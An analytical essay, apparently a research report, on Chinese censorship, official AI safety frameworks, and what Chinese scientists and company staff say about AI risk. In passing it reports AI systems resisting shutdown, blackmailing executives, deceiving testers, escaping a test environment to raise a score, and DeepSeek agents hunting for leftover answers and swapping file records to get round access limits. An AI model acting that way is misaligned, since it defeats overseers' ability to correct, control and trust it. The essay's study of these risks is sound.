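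Most of this evidence comes from the New York Times, whose reports The Star republished. Still, the car crashes may be the best guide to how China would handle news of a serious accident with a more powerful AI system, because such an accident would also involve victims and a product that the government is promoting. The Anhui crash also shows that censorship can keep regulators from acting, since they did so only after the public found out.

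### Jobs, fraud, waste and loss of control

Chinese writers discuss job losses fairly freely. In the summer of 2024, as Baidu's driverless taxis spread through Wuhan, Fortune's *China’s gig workers stress over their incomes* (2024) reported on workers who feared for their earnings. The Tsinghua sociologist Sun Liping argued that creating jobs should come before technological progress, according to China Policy's *social science scholars against robotaxi over unemployment*. Wang mentions a widely discussed case in which a Chinese court ruled that AI taking over an employee's job was not legal grounds for firing them.

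State media have sometimes ridiculed such worries. The New York Times' *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?* (2026) reports that state media compared concern about taxi drivers' jobs to the Luddite movement, in which English textile workers smashed machines in the 1810s. Readers of this coverage can still learn that drivers are worried, but also that agreeing with them may look backward.

Complaints about unemployment in general are riskier. In June 2023 Weibo blocked three prominent users, accusing them of offences including "hyping up the unemployment rate". One was apparently Wu Xiaobo, a business journalist with 4.7 million followers, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *China censors prominent journalist who raised concerns about economy* (2023). None of this was about AI, but a writer who blamed AI for high national unemployment would presumably run a similar risk.

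Fraud is a safer subject, because the government also wants to stop it. Wang says internet users can complain about scams. Fu cites Qi Xiangdong, the chairman of a cybersecurity company, who warned in a state advisory body's newspaper in February 2025 about deepfake scams. Qi's company has government contracts, so he may also gain from the warning.

Fu's most striking examples concern money and hype. These remarks all appeared on websites or in newspapers in mainland China:

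| Published | Speaker | Remark |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Robin Li, chief executive of Baidu | Repeatedly building foundation models, the large models on which other products run, is "a tremendous waste of social resources" |
| April 2025 | Song-Chun Zhu, head of a state-backed institute working on human-level AI | The field is "exciting on the surface, but chaotic when it comes to substance" |
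| April 2025 | Sun Weimin, chief engineer of the Cyberspace Administration of China | Large models are overhyped and far from being real production tools |
| July 2025 | Wu Xiaoying, economist at Peking University | Widespread investment in AI has not raised productivity across the economy |
| September 2025 | Tan Tieniu, professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences | Provinces that duplicate one another's AI projects risk overcapacity and bad debts |

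Sun works for China's main internet regulator, which oversees much of the censorship. Xi joined the criticism in July 2025, when he asked whether every province should really be developing AI, computing power and electric vehicles. Li had complained about duplicated models 20 months earlier, so he wasn't copying Xi. However, a company that already has a model benefits if others stop building them.

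Warnings about loss of control have appeared in similar places. In June 2025 a Chinese science news site carried Andrew Yao's remarks about the "existential risks" of large language models. He cited a model that sent threatening emails to company executives in an attempt to avoid being shut down. Xi's remarks on the subject give some political cover to editors who publish such warnings.

### Control or consent?

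Wang attributes the quiet of China's AI debate to control. She argues that censors keep people from reading views that conflict with the state's goals. The Party has also crushed the independent groups and jailed the lawyers who might have turned private worries into public pressure. She describes a man who dressed as a surveillance camera for a Halloween parade in Shanghai in 2023 and was seen being questioned by police. The next year, the city confined the festivities to designated venues.

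Her argument is most convincing about organised opposition. In the United States, unions, digital rights groups and parents of harmed children campaign against AI companies or sue them. A Chinese group campaigning against superintelligence would be in trouble for campaigning independently, whatever it said about AI. In 2011, King and colleagues found censors deleting all posts on a local website that supported Chen Fei, an environmental activist backed by the central government. The likely reason was his record of organising people. The absence of a Chinese movement against superintelligence is therefore very weak evidence about how many people would join one.

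The argument is weaker for individual experts. A scientist who warns that AI could kill everyone does not attack the state's surveillance powers, as Lao did, or China's isolation, as the "AI island" articles did. If censorship were the main reason few scientists discuss extinction, they should also hesitate to call AI investment wasteful, which criticizes current government policy more directly. But professors, a chief executive and an official at the internet regulator have all made similar criticisms in public.

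People who complain about waste generally want China's AI industry to succeed, while someone who wants to halt the most advanced AI rejects that goal. Fear of censorship therefore explains silence about a slowdown better than it explains silence about the risk of extinction.

Censorship can also lead people to sincerely accept AI by hiding its failures from them. A grocer in Wuhan, where many of Baidu's driverless taxis stop, told the reporter of the June 2024 article that there was little need to worry about safety because the cars must have passed an official check. He may well have meant it. But if censors had kept news of crashes from him, his confidence would still depend on censorship, and he would have no hidden worry to reveal in private.

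### What the deletions can and can't show

Most of the statements that censors deleted blame the Chinese state, or a product it is promoting, for something happening now. Most of the tolerated ones describe either a future danger or a problem the government could solve by managing AI better. Censors usually tolerate extinction warnings, unless the warnings blame Chinese leaders or a Chinese company.

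The pattern has exceptions. Lao's 2019 essay attacked state surveillance and still spread widely. If Wang is right, the articles about creative work disappeared even though they didn't obviously threaten anyone in power. The tolerated speakers are also mostly eminent. The New York Times' *China punishes ‘excessively pessimistic’ social media users* (2025) suggests that ordinary people risk punishment if they write about human extinction, because the subject is so pessimistic.

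Outsiders learn of a deletion only if someone saved the post or noticed that it had gone. China Media Project recorded that a WeChat article about the loss of old Chinese web pages disappeared within a day in May 2024. Suppose that Chinese users wrote 200 posts about extinction and censors deleted 26 of them, or 13 percent, which was the average rate in 2011. If outsiders notice one deletion in a hundred, the chance that they missed all 26 is 77 percent (0.99^26). The lack of known cases is therefore only weak evidence that censors leave the subject alone. Researchers could measure the rate by downloading such posts as they appear and checking later which were deleted, as King and colleagues did, but they would still miss posts that people decided not to write.

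## How do official texts describe AI risk, and what do they leave out?

Scientists, editors and company founders in China can judge which warnings about AI are safe to repeat by checking what officials have already said. Since 2017, Chinese leaders have gone from promising "controllable" AI to naming loss of control as a danger, but they have not suggested in any of their main texts that China should build AI more slowly.

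### From "controllable" AI to "loss of control"

In its 2017 national AI plan, the State Council, China's cabinet, set the goal of leading the world by 2030 and promised that AI would develop in a "safe, reliable and controllable" way (安全、可靠、可控). Officials have repeated these adjectives ever since. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, points out in the DigiChina forum that "controllable" can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Under the last meaning, a ministry could arguably keep the 2017 promise by buying Chinese chips.

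Chinese diplomats soon described the danger more plainly to foreigners. In July 2023 Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council that people must be able to halt AI at critical moments. That October, Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, a set of proposals addressed to other governments. It says AI should always remain under human control (始终处于人类控制之下) and opposes attempts to obstruct other countries' AI development. Two weeks later China signed the Bletchley Declaration.

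In January 2025 Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum in Davos that without working brakes "you can't step on the accelerator with confidence". He was arguing for safety controls as a way to let AI develop faster. In April, at a Politburo study session on AI, Xi spoke of unprecedented risks and called for systems for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response (技术监测、风险预警、应急响应).

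The State Council's AI Plus plan of August 2025 makes much firmer commitments on growth than on safety. It aims for AI devices, agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) and similar products to reach more than 70 percent adoption by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030, but it sets no numerical targets for safety. CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a report from a think tank under the industry ministry, quotes the plan's call for "dynamic and agile" governance, which includes no measure for judging whether officials have failed to deliver it.

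Local leaders have similar incentives. Their superiors assess them on jobs, business and tax growth, innovation and social stability, according to Alvin Wang Graylin's contribution to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), a collection from the Asia Society, an American non-profit. A serious AI accident would presumably hurt a leader's score for stability, but preventing a disaster that might happen in ten years earns no credit.

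Xi went further in 2026. In January he raised the danger of losing control at another Politburo session, speaking of future technologies in general. In July he gave the keynote at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, which Arcesati says included his first known mention of loss of control (失控) specific to AI. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a consultancy, adds in the same forum that leaders used to leave safety to the end of their remarks or mention it only briefly. Xi gave prominence to the "inherent and secondary" risks of AI (内生和衍生风险) and to early warning. A leading safety researcher joked at the conference that Xi's comments on safety "could have been written by me", according to Paul Triolo, another Asia Society contributor.

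Safety was only one of the speech's four themes. Kristy Loke, who also wrote for the Asia Society, considers openness central to all four. Openness here means that China should keep sharing its AI with the world.

Arcesati sees the phrase "inherent and secondary" as a possible sign that Xi worries about flaws in how models are designed. But Xi probably didn't coin it. Regulators had been sorting AI risks under both headings since 2025, as the law scholar Wen Yuheng explained on state television in an interview excerpted in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). Xi's speechwriters may have borrowed the regulators' wording. That makes the phrase weaker evidence of what Xi personally fears, but it suggests that experts can get their wording into a leader's speech.

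### Three versions of the safety framework

The regulators' categories come from the AI Safety Governance Framework, the most detailed official account of AI risk. A standards committee known as TC260 has published a new version every September since 2024. Its treatment of loss of control has changed a great deal:

| Version | Where loss of control appears | Main wording |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (2024) | The last item in the list of risks, under ethics | AI may in future try to "seize control from humans" |
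| 2.0 (2025) | The first item in a new appendix on trustworthy AI | Humans should keep "the final decision-making authority" |
| 3.0 (2026) | The preface, the principles and the list of risks | AI already shows signs of recursively improving itself (自我递归提升) |

In the *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024) from the standards committee TC260, the clause on loss of control follows clauses on discrimination and on changing attitudes to jobs, fertility and education. It describes AI that gathers resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and seeks power, but its heading places this risk "in the future".

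*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025), an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, reports that Version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework added proposals for circuit breakers and "one-click control" in extreme situations. The framework also contains a warning that terrorists could use AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary by SESEC, a European standards project in China, lists risk grading as another major change. The grades depend on how intelligent a system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it.

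TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes some dangers as already present. It lists, among the flaws of models themselves, that a model may take system permissions without authorisation, deceive the people testing it, hide its abilities and refuse instructions. Citing industry reports, it describes models that disabled shutdown scripts and one that broke out of its test environment into real outside systems to improve its score. The second case resembles an incident Triolo mentions, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

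A smaller change appears in the first principle. The 2024 version promised timely measures against risks to national security, the public interest and individual rights. The 2026 version adds risks to human survival and development (人类生存发展). Its principles also propose studying shared rules for "catastrophic risks" (灾难性风险), and its preface says that the speed and direction of AI progress might exceed what people can foresee and control.

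People abroad can easily quote such passages as the view of "China", so it matters who wrote them. An announcement by the state news agency Xinhua, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), says that TC260 organised research institutes and companies to draft version 3.0 under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Sheehan and Singer found Alibaba and Huawei among the organisations that version 2.0 acknowledges. An article in the state-run Science and Technology Daily, *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (Lin, 2025), less precisely credits version 2.0 to "the Chinese government" working with such organisations. The framework is therefore good evidence of what regulators, experts and large companies will publicly endorse together, but weaker evidence of what the Politburo thinks.

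The framework is also not binding. A television interviewer raised this with Wen, and in the Chinese text, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), he agrees but calls the framework a yardstick (标尺) that regulators can measure companies against. Companies therefore have reason to read it carefully.

The framework can also lead to firmer rules. Sheehan and Singer note that TC260 published a draft plan for the necessary technical standards four months after version 1.0. Ten days after version 2.0, it invited organisations to help write a standard for grading risks. By October 2025 some of the standards had taken effect, but they covered the labelling of AI-generated content, so a company faced more serious consequences for omitting a label than for having no circuit breaker.

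### How an official phrase gives permission

Once a phrase appears in an official text, scientists who use the phrase can cite that text, and anyone who objects has to explain what is wrong with the government's wording. In Kuran's terms, the phrase's effect on a speaker's reputation goes from uncertain to neutral or slightly positive.

For example, in a Chinese explainer on version 2.0, which Sheehan and Singer quote, Beijing Institute of Technology professor Hong Yanqing wrote that the framework had brought AI's "existential risks" into policy considerations. Hong could therefore discuss human extinction in print as a comment on a government-backed document. Similarly, the preface to CAICT's 2024 report on AI risk, *人工智能风险治理报告*, quotes Xi's 2023 initiative on making AI safer and more controllable, then argues that managing risk has become central to AI's future.

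The framework also borrows from Xi. Its stated principle of strengthening risk awareness and ensuring safety and control (强化风险意识、确保安全可控) closely matches Loke's summary of one of the four themes in Xi's July speech. Version 3.0 came out less than two months after that speech, and it also repeats, word for word, Xi's 2025 list of technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response.

When an official text mentions a risk, worried scientists can speak about it more easily, but scientists who aren't worried also start to repeat it. As an invented example, suppose that 30 of 100 scientists privately fear that self-improving AI will escape control. Before any official text mentions the idea, six of them voice the fear in public, along with one scientist who doesn't share it but likes the attention, so 86 percent of the speakers are sincere. After version 3.0 comes out, 24 of the worried scientists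 repeat the phrase, and so do 28 of the others, who use it in grant applications. Now only 46 percent of the speakers are sincere. A sudden rise in Chinese warnings after September 2026 could therefore include more sincere warnings as well as more insincere ones.

Official phrases can also be understood in different ways. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), found no established definition of AI "loss of control" in Chinese literature. It distinguishes between a system that stops following its rules and people losing the ability to manage it. In version 1.0, the term covers both the clause about AI seizing power and ordinary failures in applications such as self-driving cars and medical diagnosis. As with *anquan*, a scientist and an official can agree on the term while thinking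 of different dangers.

### "Coordinating development and security"

The official formula on AI is to coordinate development and security (统筹发展和安全) or, in the framework's wording, to give them equal emphasis (发展和安全并重). The Party applied it to the economy and other policy areas before AI became a major concern. It requires officials to advance AI and keep it safe without sacrificing either for the other.

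If a new danger appears, the approved response is more testing, better standards or stronger controls. Building less capable AI would mean giving up development for security, which the formula forbids. Officials also justify safety work by its benefits for growth. Version 3.0 says that preventing risks will better support innovation, and CAICT's 2026 report describes development as a "flywheel" that needs safety at its core. If safety is valuable because it supports development, it is hard to argue for stopping development to improve safety.

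The official texts do not give innovation and risk prevention equal weight. In version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, promoting innovation is the "first priority" (第一要务), while preventing risk is the starting point and the goal. The official English text of version 1.0 also includes an instruction to "prioritize the innovative development of AI". Sheehan and Singer judged in 2025 that Beijing gave more weight to development in both words and practice. *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report by the state broadcaster CNR, quotes an official researcher who praises regulatory sandboxes, where companies test products under supervision, because they leave room for mistakes.

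The preface to version 3.0 shows how the formula limits the conclusions people can draw. It warns that AI progress has begun to speed itself up and might escape human control. Some Americans who fear the same thing want to slow AI development, but the preface concludes only that the matter deserves "attention and vigilance" (关注和警惕).

CAICT handled the 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* in much the same way. Its report says that scientists issued a statement saying superintelligence carries huge potential risks, and it cites the statement's website. But it leaves out the call for a ban, so a reader who relied on the report would think the signatories had only expressed concern.

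The formula does allow emergency stops. Zhang Jun asked for the ability to halt AI, and version 2.0 proposed circuit breakers. In late 2025 Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the state-run Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, argued that the State Council should have legal power to suspend the development or deployment of specific high-risk AI. According to AI Safety in China, a newsletter by the safety organisation Concordia AI, Zhou cited scientists' warnings about human survival and wanted strict conditions to prevent abuse of the power. The newsletter also covers a report published through the World Internet Conference, which the internet regulator organises. In the report, Chinese and foreign experts proposed that governments should be able to suspend risky experiments and halt the deployment of models in an emergency.

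A Chinese scientist who wants a slowdown could therefore ask for emergency powers and argue for a low threshold for using them. A low enough threshold would have nearly the same effect as a slowdown, without anyone having to use the word. But a scientist who only wants protection against a rare disaster would also ask for emergency powers, so the request alone would not show that a scientist wants a slowdown.

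### What the texts leave out

The most obvious omission is a slowdown in AI development at home. Official texts also don't mention the Party-state as a possible source of danger. In versions 1.0 and 3.0 of the framework, the threats come from faulty models, careless companies, criminals, hackers and foreign governments. Both versions accuse certain countries of using export controls to cut off others' supplies of chips and software. Version 1.0 also warns of "cognitive warfare" and threats to "ideological security", treating the existing political order as something to protect from AI.

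Version 1.0 comes closest to discussing state misuse of AI in its clause on discrimination. It says that AI can analyse people's behaviour, social status and personality, and sort them into groups for unequal treatment, but not who would do the sorting. Lao Dongyan did identify who was responsible when she wrote about facial recognition and pandemic surveillance, and censors deleted some of her posts. Few governments list themselves among the dangers of a technology, so the omission by itself is unremarkable, but in China it is riskier for anyone else to name the government as a danger.

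The official phrase "human control" does not distinguish AI that serves humanity from AI that obeys a small group of leaders. Sheehan and Singer note that, for the Party, an AI that escapes human control also escapes the Party's control. Chinese officials' repeated use of the phrase offers no support to foreign scientists who fear that AI could make a dictatorship permanent.

Accounts of misbehaving AI also tend to leave out Chinese models. CAICT's 2026 report names OpenAI's o3, which refused to shut down in 7 of 100 tests, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, which resorted to blackmail in 84 percent of tests of a particular scenario. It then mentions research on models that behaved more safely when being tested, but identifies them only by size, up to 671 billion parameters, which is the size of DeepSeek's R1. CAICT has criticized Chinese models on other grounds. In November 2025 it published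 a security assessment of 15 coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu and rated two of them high-risk. That assessment was about errors and misuse by hackers, and a Chinese model that deceives its testers may be a more awkward subject.

Some omissions may have innocent explanations. A November 2025 government white paper on arms control linked AI to the danger of chemical weapons but not to nuclear, biological or cyber threats. AI Safety in China suggests that the government may have wanted to advertise a workshop on AI and chemical safety that China had recently co-hosted.

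Official coverage can also be milder than the document it describes. Neither Xinhua's announcement of version 3.0 of the framework nor CNR's longer report mentions catastrophic risk or self-improving AI. CNR's experts discuss contaminated training data, back doors in open-source software and how responsibility is divided. Specialists can cite the framework's strongest warnings, but someone who reads only these reports would not know that the warnings exist.

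### Growing concern or content control?

Sheehan and Singer think that Chinese concern about large-scale risks is growing, based on the new passages in version 2.0. They argue that its main audience is Chinese. If so, the passages on loss of control are less likely to have been written to impress foreigners. TC260 released version 2.0 at a domestic cybersecurity event, a week before a United Nations meeting where China presented a different AI initiative, and the first version had already led to Chinese technical standards. However, both versions came with official English translations, and according to the text, the first was meant to build agreement among governments.

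Graylin reached a more sceptical conclusion after visiting the 2026 conference in Shanghai. Contacts close to the regulators told him that "safety" in practice meant security and control of information. He found that regulators paid rather little attention to the misuse of AI for weapons, and even less to systems that escape human control. He advises foreign negotiators to propose cooperation against criminals and terrorists, because proposals about loss of control are unlikely to make much progress.

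Graylin and colleagues don't all agree. Triolo attended the same conference and saw a "major evolution" in Chinese thinking about safety. He admits that the word *anquan* has more often meant public safety and social stability in China, but thinks this is beginning to change. Loke thinks the risks Xi described overlap with Western worries about misaligned AI, though the language differs.

Much of the disagreement arises because the two accounts address different things. Sheehan and Singer looked mainly at a planning document, in which experts try to anticipate problems. Graylin asked what regulators care about now. Regulators' binding rules have mostly concerned politically sensitive content, as Sheehan and Singer also acknowledge. Both accounts can be true if concern has spread among the people who write frameworks but has not yet changed what regulators enforce. Graylin relies on private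 conversations, which should be more candid than a published text, though his contacts may not know what senior leaders think.

In a November 2025 report, CAICT ranked AI risks by how severe they would be, how likely they are and how mature the technology is, according to AI Safety in China. CAICT gives high priority to severe dangers that already exist and medium priority to data leaks by chatbots in certain industries. It rates loss of control over human-level AI "medium-low" because it would be extremely severe but is unlikely soon and the technology is immature. CAICT still recommends long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

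CAICT's ranking doesn't look like a case of experts hiding their fears. CAICT gave its reasons openly, and many sincere people put probable, present harms ahead of improbable, distant ones. Its method is open to dispute, since a 1 percent chance of an accident that kills a billion people amounts to 10 million expected deaths, which is far worse than any leak of chatbot data. The ranking fits CAICT's finding that Chinese safety tests focus on whether models comply with domestic laws, policies and values, while foreign tests put more emphasis on dangerous capabilities and intentions.

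The ranking depends on CAICT's late-2025 judgement of how soon the danger might arrive. Ten months later, version 3.0 described AI as already beginning to improve itself and listed deception and resistance to shutdown as flaws of existing models. If CAICT accepts that description, it should rank loss of control higher under its own criteria of likelihood and maturity. If it repeats the exercise and leaves the ranking unchanged, that would be reason to doubt that the new language has changed anyone's priorities.

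## What have Chinese scientists and company staff said in public?

Chinese scientists have warned since at least 2015 that AI could surpass people and might escape their control. They have often described a danger years before any official text did, but the responses they propose are much closer to the official line. Company staff say less and talk mostly about jobs.

Many of these warnings are in Chinese, so people abroad can easily miss them. In June 2025 Thomas Mahnken, an American defence analyst, told a congressional committee that he suspected there was "no parallel conversation" in China about the risks of AI. Karson Elmgren, a researcher on Chinese AI policy, quotes him in *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* and calls the general assumption "quite silly".

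### Warnings before ChatGPT

Huang Tiejun of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence wrote an article in 2015 about a "superbrain", a machine that could match or surpass the human brain. He saw no fundamental obstacle to building one and thought it might be able to improve itself. He mostly looked forward to superbrains because he expected them to be less narrow-minded than people, but he admitted that "whether we'll encounter angels or devils remains to be seen".

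In 2021 Huang and six colleagues, including Wen Gao, published one of the first substantial Chinese papers on the dangers of human-level AI. They worried about uninterpretable models, failures of algorithms and hardware, and uncontrollable machine "consciousness". Elmgren found parts of the paper muddled. At one point the researchers recommend evolutionary algorithms for giving AI human values, then say in the next paragraph that this would be extremely difficult and that only simulating a whole brain would work. This inconsistency makes it less likely that a ministry ordered the paper.

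*US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) quotes a paper by Peking University computer scientists, apparently the same one. The scientists warn that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly makes itself more capable, would by default be "catastrophic". Wasil and Durgin also quote Fang Binxing, a security engineer known abroad as the father of China's Great Firewall. Fang wrote in 2020 that AI systems would bring disasters for humanity if they had to defend their "right to survive" and were willing to harm people to do so.

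In a 2022 speech at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, Zhang Bo of Tsinghua said people had expected to lose control of robots only when the robots became about as intelligent as humans, but "we have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary". He was talking about neural networks that are unreliable and hard to explain, and did not claim that they had goals of their own. He stressed the present danger of deepfake fraud and dismissed the idea that people would use AI to create weapons.

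Zhang has also said that intelligent machines cannot completely obey people, because they need "a certain degree of freedom and initiative". That is hard to reconcile with the official promise to keep AI under human control at all times. He again questioned official assumptions in January 2026, when he closed a Beijing summit organised by Tsinghua and the AI company Zhipu. According to ChinaTalk's translation in *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026), he asked whether machines should align with humans at all, since humans are greedy and deceptive.

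### Warnings since ChatGPT

Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told the United Nations Security Council in July 2023 that AI could cause human extinction in the short or long term, and that people had not yet given superintelligence "any practical reasons why they should protect humankind". He spoke in English, and the state-run Global Times published his speech the next day. MIRI quotes him as saying, on a panel with the American senator Bernie Sanders in April 2026, that nobody had a practical way to make superintelligence safe enough.

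Andrew Yao was blunter at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024, where he compared building advanced AI to creating a new species far more powerful than people and said that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated" (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*). Speaking about existential risks in June 2025, he warned that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people".

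Zhou Bowen directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, another state-backed institute. At the 2024 conference he proposed what he calls the 45-degree law. On a graph with an AI system's capability on one axis and its safety on the other, Zhou wants progress to follow the diagonal, so that each gain in capability comes with an equal gain in safety. Taken strictly, the law requires developers to slow down whenever safety research can't keep pace. Zhou has often said that safety work lags behind, but he uses the law to ask for more of it, not to ask developers to wait.

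Zhou's laboratory also does the work he asks for. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), a report on the following year's conference in Shanghai, describes the laboratory's tests of 18 leading models for warning signs of dangers such as deception and self-replication. At the same conference, an official from China's planning agency cited the 45-degree law as a leading example of Chinese thinking about safety.

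Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025. That July he gave a keynote speech in Shanghai that included one slide on safety. He said that AI was already showing some ability to improve itself, and that once it controlled its own training it could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". According to Concordia AI, he had not spoken publicly about such dangers before. The published summary of the April session doesn't show whether he raised them with the Politburo.

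### What company staff say

DeepSeek staff rarely speak in public. In November 2025 its founder, Liang Wenfeng, sent a senior researcher, Chen Deli, to Wuzhen, where the founders of five other Hangzhou technology companies appeared in person. According to the summary in Geopolitechs' *China's "Hangzhou Six Young Dragons" Share the Stage* (2025), Chen expected a "honeymoon period" of three to five years in which people and AI would achieve more together. He said AI would begin to take people's jobs in five to ten years, and technology companies should act as "whistle-blowers" by warning which jobs were at risk. In ten to twenty years, he said, AI might replace so much human labour that it destabilised society, and companies would have to become "guardians" of human safety.

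Chen added that AI might surpass human intelligence and become an independent "subject" instead of a tool. But the harm he described was mass unemployment and the disorder it could cause. He didn't mention extinction or AI that resists shutdown. By his schedule, companies don't need to start blowing the whistle until about 2030.

Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot AI, was more openly in favour of pressing ahead. At the Beijing summit in January 2026, he quoted a conversation with his company's model, Kimi, about why people should keep developing human-level AI. According to the conversation, giving it up would mean giving up the upper limit of human civilisation, and fear must not be allowed to halt progress. Yang was raising money, so he would presumably have said this whatever he privately feared.

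In December 2024 seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed safety commitments released by an industry alliance that the industry ministry guides. Five more had signed by July 2025. The revised text commits them to preventing risks in "frontier fields", but as Concordia AI points out, it doesn't define those risks.

*DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a technical paper that lists Liang last among more than 100 authors, contains the sentence "Agent execution is untrustworthy." This is the sixth of seven design considerations for DeepSeek's sandboxes, the sealed-off computing environments in which the company trains agents. The paper explains that agents may corrupt files, use up resources or interfere with other programs. Engineers would need to plan for this even if they thought that AI would never threaten anyone's life.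 In September 2026, however, some readers took the paper as a warning from Liang himself, and Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, reported that it "bluntly warns" that the behaviour of AI agents can be untrustworthy.

Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发新论文！让智能体干活得解决“开工”难题*, an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes a DeepSeek paper's section on misbehaviour by AI agents. During training, agents searched the platform's own files for leftover answers to their tasks. After DeepSeek restricted access, some agents swapped the records of where files were stored to try to read protected files by another route. The company concluded that no single mechanism could prevent all such behaviour.

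DeepSeek could have left this section out of an engineering paper. By publishing it, the company acknowledged that its agents cheat and try to get around restrictions. Official accounts of misbehaving AI rarely mention Chinese models doing this. A Chinese journalist was then able to report it to Chinese readers. But neither the paper nor the article connects this behaviour to any wider danger, so Liang's signature is very weak evidence that he worries about a catastrophe.

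### Do scientists follow the official line?

If scientists were only repeating official phrases, those phrases should appear in official texts first. The table compares eight claims with the earliest similar official wording. That wording comes from the texts already discussed and a few others cited by Singer and colleagues or Wasil and Durgin. In one of these, a set of security requirements issued in early 2024, the standards committee TC260 asks companies to be cautious about models that can "deceive humans, self-replicate, or self-modify".

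| Claim | Speaker | Similar official wording | Who came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI may improve itself | Huang Tiejun, 2015 | "Self-modify", TC260 requirements, early 2024 | Scientist, by about nine years |
| AI may fight people to survive | Fang Binxing, 2020 | "Seize control from humans", safety framework 1.0, September 2024 | Scientist, by about four years |
| People have lost control of simple AI | Zhang Bo, 2022 | "Loss of control" used for ordinary failures, safety framework 1.0, September 2024 | Scientist, by about two years |
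| AI may cause human extinction | Yi Zeng, July 2023 | "Existential risks", Hong Yanqing's account of safety framework 2.0, September 2025 | Scientist, by about two years |
| Safety should keep pace with capability | Zhou Bowen, July 2024 | Equal emphasis on development and safety, generative AI rules, July 2023 | Officials, by one year |
| Intelligent models will deceive people | Andrew Yao, June 2025 | "Deceive humans", TC260 requirements, early 2024 | Officials, by more than a year |
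| Self-improving AI may exceed human forecasts and control | Zheng Nanning, July 2025 | Almost the same words, safety framework 3.0, September 2026 | Scientist, by 14 months |
| AI will cost people their jobs | Chen Deli, November 2025 | Risks to employment, official explainer of a Party decision, July 2024 | Officials, by 16 months |

Scientists made five of the eight claims in the table before officials did, and all five concern dangers. Zhou's 45-degree law, the only remedy in the table, came a year after the official wording it resembles. Huang's preference for stronger shields over a slowdown also fits the official formula of advancing development and security together. Scientists seem freer to describe AI's possible dangers than to propose how China should respond.

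The dates depend on how closely the wording has to match. In November 2023 China signed the Bletchley Declaration, which mentions "catastrophic" harm from AI. If that counts as a warning about extinction, Zeng was less than four months ahead of the government. Earlier official texts may also exist. The comparison also leaves out any warning that officials never took up. Zhang Bo's view that intelligent machines can't completely obey people is therefore not in the table, although it departs further from the official line than anything listed there.

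Scientists also help to write official texts, so the two columns aren't fully independent. In 2021 an advisory body to the science ministry published ethical norms that called for AI to remain under human control at all times. The body's chair was Xue Lan, a Tsinghua professor of public policy. When he repeats the phrase, he may be following the official line, but he also helped to create it. The 2026 safety framework resembles Zheng's speech, perhaps for a similar reason, but nobody has shown that its drafters took the idea from him.

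The early dates make insincerity less likely. In 2015 Huang had no official phrase to copy and little to gain from discussing machines that might turn out to be dangerous. But he also had no official position to contradict, so the article doesn't show that he would have contradicted one.

### What they say in Chinese and in English

Chinese scientists have discussed extinction in Chinese too, which suggests they don't raise it only to please foreigners. In March 2024 Zhang Hongjiang, founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, joined a panel in Beijing organised by The Intellectual, a Chinese science platform on WeChat. *Where Does China Stand in the AI Wave?* (Bit Wise, 2024) is a translation of the discussion. Zhang said he had once heard that 95 percent of research spending on equipment for nuclear power plants goes on safety. He asked whether AI should spend 10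 or 15 percent on safety, "because this technology may also lead to human extinction".

Zhang made the remark in passing while answering a question about funding, and the panel spent most of its time on talent, data and whether small models had a future. He suggested a smaller share than the one-third of research budgets that Chinese and foreign scientists had demanded in a joint statement five months earlier, but he described the danger as starkly as the English statements do.

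Zeng has used similar language for both audiences. In a 2023 statement that Wasil and Durgin include in their collection of Chinese views, he said that a superintelligence might see people as people see ants. He blamed humans, who treat other species badly and so give a superintelligence little reason to treat people well. In his speech at the Security Council, he also asked why a superintelligence would protect people, but he used the question to argue for international cooperation.

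Statements in English and Chinese differ mainly in what the speakers ask for. In English, speakers tend to ask for cooperation between countries. Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, wrote in April 2025 that China and the United States should build trust to address AI's "existential risks". In Chinese, Zhang Hongjiang talked about research budgets, Huang about investment in defences and Zhang Bo about the duties of entrepreneurs. A scientist who sincerely wanted all of these things would probably also make different requests in each language, because the Chinese public can't negotiate with the US government.

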